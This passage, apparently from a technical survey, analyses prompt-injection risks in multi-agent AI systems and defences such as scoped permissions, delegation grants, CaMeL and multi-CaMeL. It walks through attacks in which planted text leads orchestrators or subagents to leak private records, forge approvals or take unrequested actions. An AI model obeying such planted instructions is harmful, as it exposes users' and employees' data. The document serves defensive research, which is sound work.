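User approval doesn't help much if the request doesn't show what the new agent will receive. In versions of the coding agent CodeWhale before 0.8.26, the request to create a subagent looked like an ordinary task, but approving it also gave the subagent a shell and permission to use it without further approval (Enginsight, *CVE-2026-45374*).

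### Which flaws could a better model resist?

One way to separate model flaws from software flaws is to imagine a model that always recognises planted instructions when it has enough information to do so. Any flaw that would remain with such a model needs a software change.

| Flaw | Could a better model resist it? | Software change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw copies the parent's memory | Partly. It could ignore planted text, but private information would still spread | Copy only what the role needs |
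| OpenClaw gives subagents unnecessary tools | Partly. It could refuse to misuse them | Enforce a tool list for each role |
| Memory goes out of date | No, if the correction never reaches the subagent | Check a log of changes before acting |
| A subagent stops its sibling | Partly. It could refuse or ask the parent | Allow control only over an agent's own descendants |
| Poisoned memory in Claude Code | Partly, if the origin of the note is visible | Version 2.1.50 removed user memories from the system prompt |
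| Now Assist agents recruit each other | Yes, if the first agent recognises the planted text | No patch; customers can separate teams and require approval |
| A link instructs ChatGPT's Agent Builder | Hardly. The instructions arrive as if the user had sent them | OpenAI removed the link parameter |
| OpenClaw creates a child outside the sandbox | No. The child lacks the sandbox even if nobody attacks | Version 2026.3.1 rejects the request |
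| CodeWhale hides the shell access it grants | No. The user still approves more than the request shows | Fixed in version 0.8.26 |

If a framework copies the orchestrator's memory to its subagents, planted text is most dangerous when it enters through the orchestrator, because every new subagent can inherit it. But replacing the orchestrator with a more resistant model wouldn't restore a missing sandbox or ensure that a running subagent is notified when its instructions change.

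## Who should hold which permissions

If a framework enforces a tool list for each role, a misled subagent can use only the tools on its own list. These lists don't limit the orchestrator in the same way, because it can still call every subagent.

### What the orchestrator can cause

An agent's effective authority is its own tools plus the effective authority of every agent it can call:

E(a) = T(a) ∪ E(b₁) ∪ … ∪ E(bₙ)

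Here T(a) is what agent a can do with its own tools, and b₁ to bₙ are the agents it can call. The table applies this to the staff-records system for a user who is allowed to see the private table.

| Agent | Own tools | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Read both tables | Read both tables |
| Email agent | Send to any address | Send to any address |
| Orchestrator | None | Read both tables, send to any address |
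| Single agent, for comparison | Read both tables, send to any address | Read both tables, send to any address |

The orchestrator has no tools, but it can get the database agent to read the social security numbers and the email agent to send them to a stranger. It therefore has the same effective authority as a single agent with both tools. Dividing the tools reduced the subagents' authority but not the orchestrator's.

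Even the subagents' authority stays small only if they can't call one another. ServiceNow's agents could call one another, so an agent that categorised tickets could also cause changes to records. The formula also omits the influence a subagent has through its reports. In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent couldn't call the orchestrator, but its report led the orchestrator to send the email despite user-level access control.

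*EAIR* (2026) describes a test of this gap. An employee assistant can search only a public directory, while a specialist agent can read full records. A low-privilege user makes an ordinary planning request without asking for private data. The assistant has to consult the specialist, so the record is protected only if one of the two agents enforces the user's access rights.

A developer can reduce the orchestrator's authority by limiting what it may ask for. If D(a, b) is the set of things that a may have b do, the formula becomes

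E(a) = T(a) ∪ (E(b₁) ∩ D(a, b₁)) ∪ … ∪ (E(bₙ) ∩ D(a, bₙ))

If ordinary software rejects every request to email an address outside the company, the orchestrator can't email the numbers to a stranger, however badly an attacker misleads it.

A list of permissions still doesn't show which ones are dangerous together. A payroll manager may need the orchestrator to look up social security numbers in one request and to email an outside accountant in another. If the manager asks only for the email and the orchestrator also looks up the numbers, it may leak them without taking any forbidden step. This is harder for a permission scheme to prevent than an agent's attempt to use a forbidden tool.

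### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. It is hard to apply to an orchestrator, whose job changes with every request. Over a month, the orchestrator may need every tool the company has, but to tell Dana which department Mark works in, it only needs to read one public table and send one message to one address. Basing its permissions on this request instead of on its role would keep it from reading the private table.

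In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is the combination problem applied to reading. The paper drew over 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project is still at the comment stage, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for it.

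Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to a separate NIST request widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. For now, developers have to do this themselves.

### Tools divided by role and the Rule of Two

Dividing tools by role is the easiest design to implement, and products such as Claude Code already support it. It prevents a subagent from directly using a tool outside its role. But an orchestrator can get around this restriction by calling a subagent that has the right tool for each step, and some of Paul and Nandy's attacks on coordination still succeeded against this design.

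Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with combinations more directly. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (such as a record or a file) or communicate externally.

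An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and send information out should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, because stealing data by prompt injection requires all three abilities. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads spam, can search the user's inbox and can send messages.

A developer could apply this rule to the staff-records system and miss the problem. A read-only database agent has A and B, because outsiders may be able to write to the table it reads. The email agent has C. The orchestrator's own tools give it none of the three. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, and subagents normally start with a fresh context window, so a developer could count each subagent as a separate session. But the orchestrator reads reports based on untrusted text and can reach both private data and email through its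 subagents. Its effective authority therefore includes all three properties, and the rule works here only if developers count effective authority.

Meta suggests ways to remove each property, and each has a drawback in this system. Removing A would mean keeping text from untrusted people out of the table or filtering it before an agent reads it. Removing B would mean no longer answering questions about private records. Restricting C to trusted recipients would limit the system least if most messages stay inside the company. But this restriction wouldn't be enough if the database agent can also write to the public table, as in Naik and colleagues' smaller systems, because that agent would then have all three properties by itself.

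An agent can also switch properties during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. In a multi-agent system, the switch has to cover every subagent the orchestrator can call, because data can still leave through any subagent that can send messages. Meta also says the rule doesn't replace least privilege or cover an agent's own mistakes.

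### Permissions that shrink at each delegation

An orchestrator can give a subagent a narrower set of permissions than its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, calls this privilege attenuation. An agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions that part requires, such as read access to certain rows of a table. If an attacker compromises a subagent deep in the chain, the damage is limited to what those permissions allow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a document-analysis agent that tries to write to the user's mailbox. Even if the agent is fully compromised, the attempt fails because the agent was never given that permission.

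Software needs to enforce the limits because limits that exist only as text can be lost during delegation. *MasDrift* (2026) points out that a subagent can receive the user's goal without the user's restrictions. For example, if the user asks for a staff summary "without salaries", the orchestrator may ask the subagent for a staff summary and leave out the restriction.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests such a scheme. Each agent holds a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation it may start. An agent can create a grant for a subagent only if every item stays within its own grant and the new grant allows fewer levels of delegation. Software outside the model checks every action that moves data.

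In their example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting. The formatter is allowed to transform the text and send it to the user. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to send clauses to an outside address, the software blocks the transfer because that address isn't in the formatter's grant. The formatter also can't create a helper with permission to send to that address.

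However, these rules let an orchestrator pass on every permission it has, as long as it reduces the number of levels. Somebody still has to choose a smaller set, and a misled orchestrator may pass on everything. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules about which permissions an agent may grant, and an outside verifier for agents that can't judge whom to trust.

Permissions also start shrinking only below the orchestrator, so this doesn't limit the orchestrator itself. DelegateGuard limits the orchestrator through the first grant, which trusted software creates for the user's task. For the question about Mark, this grant could cover public staff data and two destinations, the user and Dana. OMNI-LEAK would then fail at two points, because the grant covers neither the private data nor the attacker's address.

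Suppose the payroll manager asks the orchestrator to send one employee's social security number to the outside accountant. The grant has to include private data and the accountant's address. A misled orchestrator could send all 100 numbers instead, and an attacker who can read the accountant's mail would get them. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if the destination is both permitted and visible to the attacker, no monitor of this kind can prevent such a leak without checking the content or quantity of the data.

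The tests included 45 attacks on five kinds of office work. One open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and another did so in 44, and the software blocked the action every time. In a separate study of longer conversations, attenuation reduced leakage from 84.4% to 20%, which is still too high for confidential data.

Somebody also has to label the data and define the first grant. The prototype uses a template for each kind of task instead of inferring what the user wants from free text. If the template is too broad, the software enforces permissions that are too broad.

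### Credentials that expire with the task

Agents use credentials, such as keys and tokens, to access other systems. Many developers give an agent a long-lived key because that is the quickest way to get it working. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that such keys often grant broad access, work for anyone who holds them, and are stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends creating a token for each task and exchanging it for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. A thief could use a stolen 90-day key for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. The credential can also record who authorised the work. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a credential that names the human owner as issuer and one particular agent as subject. It expires on a set date and can be revoked earlier. *Delegation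 Without Trust* (2026) would require a cryptographic trail linking every agent's authority to a grant from a human.

Such credentials make it easier to stop a subagent that is still working after the user cancels the task. In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a subagent that resumes from a queue an hour later can't act. OpenAI warns that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress, and that stopping the task may leave its tokens valid, so a company needs to be able to revoke credentials and stop tasks.

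Short-lived credentials do little to prevent the leak in OMNI-LEAK, where the agents read the data and email it within a single request. A 15-minute credential would still be valid for both steps, and the payroll manager would be correctly recorded as having authorised the work. The main drawback of short-lived credentials is the need for software to issue and renew them. Tasks that take hours need renewals, and if renewal is automatic, the agent has a long-lived credential in practice.

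### A forged approval in a four-agent system

A fixed check asks at the last moment whether an action is permitted, without relying on the judgement of the model that wants to take it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured what such a check adds. They used LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, to build a system with four parts:

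1. The Supervisor passes the task to the other agents in a fixed order. It is ordinary code, so the system has no orchestrator.
2. The Researcher retrieves information.
3. The Validator reviews the proposed action and approves or blocks it.
4. The Executor carries out approved actions on a store of 1,000 email records.

The Researcher and Validator ran on the open model Gemma 4 31B. Safin and colleagues ran all 60 tasks (36 safe and 24 unsafe) three times for each main condition.

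In the first attack, memory poisoning, a routine that forged an approval replaced the Validator. In the second, called agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document with a false claim that someone had already approved the action. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary without learning where the claim came from.

The defence makes the Executor check that the approval carries a signed token, which is valid once and only for that task. A separate program, the policy oracle, must also confirm that a written policy permits the action.

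Safin and colleagues measured compromised judgement separately from harm. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack skipped or overcame the Validator's review. The Validator's review can therefore be compromised without the system doing harm. In the last row of the table, an extra model called the Observer removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary.

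| Attack | Token and policy check | Unsafe actions executed | Judgement bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking, with Observer | On | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The check stopped every unsafe action that the forged approvals would have let through. The replacement routine never called a model, so the 100% bypass rate doesn't measure the model's judgement. The agent hijacking tests did involve that judgement, and the model resisted every attempt, so the check had nothing to stop.

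But the Validator also blocked about half of the safe tasks because it treated the false approval as suspicious. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company's work would have succeeded. The check can only block tasks the Validator has approved, so it probably didn't cause the fall in blocked safe tasks from 59.3% to 49.1%. With the Observer, the Validator blocked 8 of 108 safe runs instead of 53, but it wrongly approved 3 of 72 unsafe ones, all of which the check blocked. The planted claim was conspicuous, so a subtler one might get past both models more often.

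Safin and colleagues tested which part of the defence mattered by repeating the memory poisoning attack with no check, the token alone, the policy alone, and both. The attacker had the secret key for signing tokens. The token alone gave no protection, and the policy alone worked as well as both together. The team ran each condition only once over the 60 tasks, but the result follows almost directly from the design, since an attacker with the key can sign anything. They didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should help.

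In the main tests, Safin and colleagues copied the policy from the labels they used to grade the tasks, so a rate of 0% shows only that the software enforced the policy it was given. They repeated the attacks with a short list of permitted actions written without access to the labels, and the rate stayed at 0%. However, the same group wrote both policies, and the two policies agreed on all 60 tasks. A company's first attempt at a policy might fit its work less well.

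This is good evidence that software can contain a compromised reviewer. It is weaker evidence that software can contain a compromised orchestrator, because the policy applies to one action and its resources at a time. If the list permits both reading the private table and emailing the accountant, an orchestrator that does both passes each check.

### Remembering what happened earlier

The software can catch a harmful combination of actions only if it keeps a record of earlier ones. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking each action against a list of action types that must not occur together in a session, such as reading confidential data and sending an external message. Once an agent has done the first, the software blocks the second.

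The record has to cover the whole chain of agents, because the database agent's own history contains only a read and the email agent's contains only a message. Muruaga's system keeps one record for the session and passes it down the chain, and an agent that receives delegated work can't remove a prohibition. The software also has to check actions one at a time, or two subagents working in parallel could each get permission before either action appears in the record.

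To test the system against an attacker who already controls the model, Muruaga inserted the harmful tool call after the first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to 0% in all four domains. AgentDojo tests single agents, so this result supports the check on combinations but doesn't show how well it works with an orchestrator. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 separate scenarios, with chains of two to eight levels.

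The guarantee applies only to combinations on the list. With 20 types of action there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and somebody has to decide which are dangerous. Muruaga also assumes that the attacker can't work across sessions. An orchestrator could save private data to a shared file today, and another session could email the file tomorrow. The software would catch this only if the file kept its confidential label.

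Some unwanted actions don't involve a dangerous pair. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices pays to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to make a new contract. Muruaga addresses such cases by having the person who starts the session declare which resources and actions the task covers. In the tests, this cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. An attack can still succeed if it uses only actions that the declared task needs. Systems such as CaMeL also track where the data in each action came from.

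### Human approval

A person can notice that an action makes no sense for the task, even if every rule permits it. But approval takes time, and people get used to saying yes. If a company handles 1,000 requests a day and each needs a 30-second approval, the approvals take more than eight hours a day. If an attack reaches the approver once every five days, the approver sees one bad request in 5,000 and would be right 99.98% of the time by approving everything.

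NIST compares this to attacks in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar risk of alarm fatigue and recommend interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Both arguments are plausible, but they are based on experience with other systems, not on measurements of people supervising orchestrators.

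When an orchestrator has been misled, the content of the approval request matters most. "Send email to the accountant?" looks routine in a way that "Send 100 social security numbers from the private table to the accountant?" does not. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the action's effect, the resource it uses and the destination. Ordinary software should write this description, because a misled orchestrator may write a misleading one. OpenAI also notes that approving messages before they go out doesn't undo an earlier read of sensitive data, which could leak by another route.

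The user could instead approve a whole plan in advance, an option NIST mentions. The user is then interrupted less often and can see when a plan both reads private data and sends a message outside. This works only if the software requires approval again when the orchestrator adds a step. Otherwise, a false error message could still lead the orchestrator to run code that nobody approved.

### What tight permissions cost

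Tight permissions have measurable drawbacks, but they limit agents less than developers often claim. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo, the task completion rate of Muruaga's system was 8.6 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected system in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another. Its check added at most 0.24 milliseconds to 99% of decisions. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' study of longer conversations, agents completed every task with the protection on. In the memory poisoning tests, Safin and colleagues' policy check blocked none of the safe tasks.

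However, the researchers knew the tasks when they wrote these policies. In the main DelegateGuard tests, each of the five kinds of work has only one legitimate destination for the data. A company that processes the same kind of invoices every week could probably do as well. A company whose orchestrator handles whatever employees ask would have to write many more policies or accept more refusals, and none of these studies measures the work of writing them.

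Refusals can also reduce security. OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight. It recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding the agent's access as evidence grows that the limits work. Tomašev and colleagues have the opposite worry, that agents competing on price and speed will skip expensive checks. They propose mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions, and lighter ones for routine work.

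A developer can limit the number of failed requests by applying the strictest rules only to requests that need both private data and a way to send it out. If 10% of requests need both and the rules make 13.9% of those fail, the rules cause about 1.4% of all requests to fail. The framework would have to decide which rules apply before the orchestrator reads anything untrusted. After that, a subagent's report that it needs a missing permission would not be enough reason for the framework to add it.

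## Keeping untrusted data out of instructions between agents

Permissions limit what a misled orchestrator can do, but planted text can still steer it towards anything those permissions allow. Another kind of defence keeps the text away from the model that chooses the actions. That model plans from the user's request alone and never reads what the tools return. This protects a single agent well, but it can fail in a multi-agent system when one agent writes instructions for the next.

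### A planner that never reads the data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores their results in named variables, and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

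Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as variable 1 and reports only that variable 1 now exists.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show variable 2 to the user.

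If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The design would also stop the attacks in which false error messages got orchestrators to run hostile code, because the privileged model would never read the messages that seemed to call for an extra step.

The quarantined model may pass an answer directly to the privileged one only if software can check it first, for example by confirming that it is in a short list of permitted categories. Willison warned against passing on anything else, because a model that has read an attack can repeat it in its output. He also called the proposal "pretty bad", since it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

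### How CaMeL tracks each value

In the two-model design, an attacker can still change the data a plan uses without changing the plan itself. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return a different address, and the privileged model, which receives only a variable name, sends the document there.

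Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. The privileged model (the planner, from here on) writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. If the program extracts an address from an email, the address keeps the email's "untrusted" label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

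CaMeL therefore offers two kinds of protection. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted input determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can affect whether the program takes a branch such as "if the meeting is tomorrow, send a reminder", but it can't add a branch that the planner didn't write. The second comes from the policies, which limit what the program may do with untrusted or private data.

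Neither protection depends on recognising an attack. Willison argues that a filter catching 99% of attacks is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

### Three protected agents that leak data

CaMeL protects one agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether a system is safe if each of its agents runs CaMeL separately. Their example has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. Each agent has its own planner, quarantined model and interpreter. They use GPT-5.2 for every model role. The user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job-applicant information, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

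1. The orchestrator's planner writes a program that gets the records from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise them, and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's planner writes a program with one query. The records, including the planted instruction, go into a variable that the planner never sees.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarises the records, and the planted instruction survives in the summary.
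4. The orchestrator's program joins the summary to the planner's own words and sends the combined text to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent treats this text as its user's request. Its planner reads the planted instruction there and writes a program that sends the summary to Julie on Slack and to the attacker by email.

The first two programs are the same with and without the attack. No planner broke CaMeL's rules, and each agent followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's request. The system failed when untrusted data entered that request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it passes to the next agent.

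A more resistant orchestrator wouldn't have helped, because its planner never read the planted text. The notification agent's planner did read it, so a more resistant model there might have refused. A policy that lets the notification agent email any address its user supplies would have allowed the attacker's address, because it arrived in the user's request. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked it.

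*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the common suggestion of rephrasing messages between agents to disrupt the spread of an attack. Rephrasing may remove some planted text, but the summary in step 3 left the instruction intact, and in OMNI-LEAK a paraphrase seemed to make the attack harder to recognise. The same document also recommends labelling data with its origin and keeping the label through every handoff, which addresses the cause more directly.

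Peters-Gill and colleagues don't give a success rate for the job-applicant attack, so their result shows only that such a leak is possible. Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks, including OMNI-LEAK, which requires the database agent to add a query after reading planted text.

### Why protecting each agent doesn't protect the system

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general for one common type of system, in which the agents form a tree and the user talks only to the agent at the top. Every other agent has one parent, which calls it as a tool and acts as its user. The researchers show that such a system lacks control-flow integrity if it has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

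The proof makes two assumptions about what agents can do:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to call the tool and return the result.
- For any two calls that an agent can make, some request leads it to make the first and then the second, with the second call's input depending on the first call's result. Both calls can go to the same tool or subagent.

Most useful assistants meet both assumptions, since "look this up and then use the answer" is an ordinary request.

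Because the agents form a tree and there are at least two of them, the agent with the untrusted tool must have a parent or a child.

Suppose the agent with the untrusted tool has a child agent. By the second assumption, some request leads it to use the tool and then give the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child plans from that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data. For example, an orchestrator might read a web page itself and then instruct an email agent based on its contents.

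Suppose instead that the agent has a parent. By the first assumption, the parent can ask it to use the tool and return the result. By the second, the parent can then call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on that result. In the staff-records system, the orchestrator might ask the database agent for Mark's department and then ask it who else works there. Whoever filled in the department field has written part of the database agent's second instruction. In the proof, the parent calls the same agent twice because a system of two agents has no third. In the job-applicant leak, the data went to a third agent instead.

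Either way, untrusted data helps determine the system's plan for at least one request. The proof concerns what the system can guarantee. It doesn't show that untrusted data affects the plan for every request, or that the agent receiving the instruction will obey the attacker, since a resistant model may still refuse.

The second assumption is slightly too loose as written. It also covers a parent that uses a tool's result to choose between two prewritten instructions, because the child's input then "depends" on the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count that as a violation elsewhere in the paper. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, that text from the result can enter the instruction. This is normal in today's agent frameworks, where an orchestrator can send any text to a subagent. It also suggests a solution, which is to prevent agents from putting text from tool results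 into instructions.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension, Multi-CaMeL, that gives each call between agents two channels. The message channel carries the instruction, which the child's planner reads. The variables channel carries data that the planner can't see. The child's program can fetch a variable when it runs, but by then the planner has written the program.

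In the job-applicant example, the call to the notification agent changes roughly as follows:

```
Individual CaMeL:
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)

Multi-CaMeL:
notification_agent(
    message = "Send the attached summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

In the second version, the notification agent's planner receives the summary's destination but not its contents. The planted instruction may still appear in the Slack message Julie reads, but it can't make the agent send an email.

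The interpreter enforces a rule that no message may depend on the output of any tool, so security doesn't rely on each planner following its prompt's instruction to use the right channel. The rule covers trusted tools too. An orchestrator can't copy even a date from the user's own calendar into a message, and has to pass it as a variable instead. The interpreter also keeps each value's labels when the value moves to another agent, so a policy can still take the value's origin into account.

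The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The orchestrator's messages therefore depend only on trusted information, and so do the programs that subagents write from those messages. Replacing each call to a subagent with that subagent's program, level by level, produces a single program for the whole system, whose code untrusted text does not influence.

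This argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but CaMeL's doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable as depending on the balance. Anyone who sees "yes" still learns that the balance is high. (The paper's example needs one more variable but works the same way.) The paper also shows that CaMeL can leak a secret one bit at a time by rerunning failed programs, because whether the policy blocks a run can depend on the secret.

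Multi-CaMeL doesn't rerun failed programs, but it inherits the first flaw, which might let a tool's result affect a message without the interpreter detecting it. An attacker would struggle to pass a whole planted instruction this way, because each skipped step reveals only which of a few prepared values applies. Still, the current software doesn't fully provide the guarantee that the design is meant to give.

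The guarantee also applies only to trees. In some of the products described earlier, agents message one another directly or share memory files, and a subagent may keep its conversation from one request to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the principle could extend to such systems, but haven't built or proved an extension.

### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can still influence which planned branch runs. If the orchestrator's program calls one subagent when an invoice is overdue and another when it isn't, a false date on the invoice determines which one it calls. This is called branch steering, and it doesn't violate control-flow integrity because the planner wrote both branches.

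How much damage this can do depends on what branches the program contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. More branches make an agent more useful, but they also give an attacker more to choose from. For example, one branch might close any cookie notice. An attacker could then disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website.

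An attacker can also misuse data within a correct plan, as with Bob's address. CaMeL relies on policies to prevent this, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without any. This was reasonable because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose, and because showing that control-flow integrity fails is enough to show that the full protection fails. Still, their multi-CaMeL results cover only half of what CaMeL is meant to do.

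In one of their published runs, the user asks the system to look at the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, invite Dora to Slack and send each of them feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, the system ignores the instruction planted on the websites, but it takes Dora's email address from her website and invites that address to the company's Slack. Anyone able to edit the page could probably have replaced the address with their own and received the invitation without changing the system's plan.

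Garby and colleagues prove that their own system has a stronger property, which would also rule out branch steering. Under this property, changing the untrusted input cannot change the probability of any visible action, except that the program may fail to finish. Few useful tasks fully meet this standard, since even a summary of an email has to change when the email does. Their system therefore lets a developer explicitly approve particular exceptions, which a reviewer can then inspect.

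### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To measure these effects, Peters-Gill and colleagues used MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across four settings: office work, banking, Slack and travel. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four subagents and added an orchestrator. The office setting, for example, has an email agent, a calendar agent and a drive agent. Dividing the tools didn't make the tasks noticeably harder. Models without CaMeL completed 71.7% of them on average, compared with 71.0% on the original AgentDojo.

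They ran 949 attacks for each model in each of three conditions. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

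Two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for about 94% of the successful attacks without CaMeL. The average of 12.9% is therefore weak evidence about a system built with a current model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a low attack success rate too, but it completes only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons.

Individual CaMeL removed nearly all the successful attacks. The rates of 0.5% and 0.4% correspond to nine attacks out of 4,745 across the five models, and all nine used boundary laundering. The measured advantage of multi-CaMeL over individual CaMeL comes from those nine runs.

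Boundary laundering could be more common in practice than in these tests. The attacks come from a single-agent benchmark, so they were not written to pass through one agent and take effect in the next. An attacker who knew that each agent ran CaMeL would design attacks to do this. But the attack works only if the orchestrator's program puts retrieved text into an instruction and the next planner follows it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this condition.

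### Why a score of zero doesn't prove robustness

GPT-5.5 scored 0.0% without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it no longer needs one, because MultiAgentDojo is a fixed benchmark. Even for attacks of the same kind, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker adapts. A language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, using only the success rate of each version and without being told which defence is in place. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. For a second filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. These filters had learned to detect the usual wording of an attack,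 which the attacker could change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise concludes that a defence should not be considered robust if its developers tested it only on fixed benchmarks.

Other tests also suggest that current models aren't immune. Thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models about 3–4% of the time. Anthropic had professional attackers target Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same generation as Fable 5, while it used a browser. Without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded, and attackers given ten attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios. The safeguards then in use cut the rate to 6.5%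 of attempts, and an updated set cut it to zero. These tests differ too much to compare directly, but all of them found weaknesses in models that do well on fixed attacks.

The same caution applies to multi-CaMeL's 0.0%, but the main evidence for multi-CaMeL is its design. If the interpreter enforces its rule, planted text can't add a step to the plan, however the attacker words it. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, and explain that rewording can't defeat it when its policies are correct. The remaining risks, which MultiAgentDojo wasn't designed to test for, are errors in the interpreter or the policies and harmful actions that the plan already allows.

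### The cost in completed tasks

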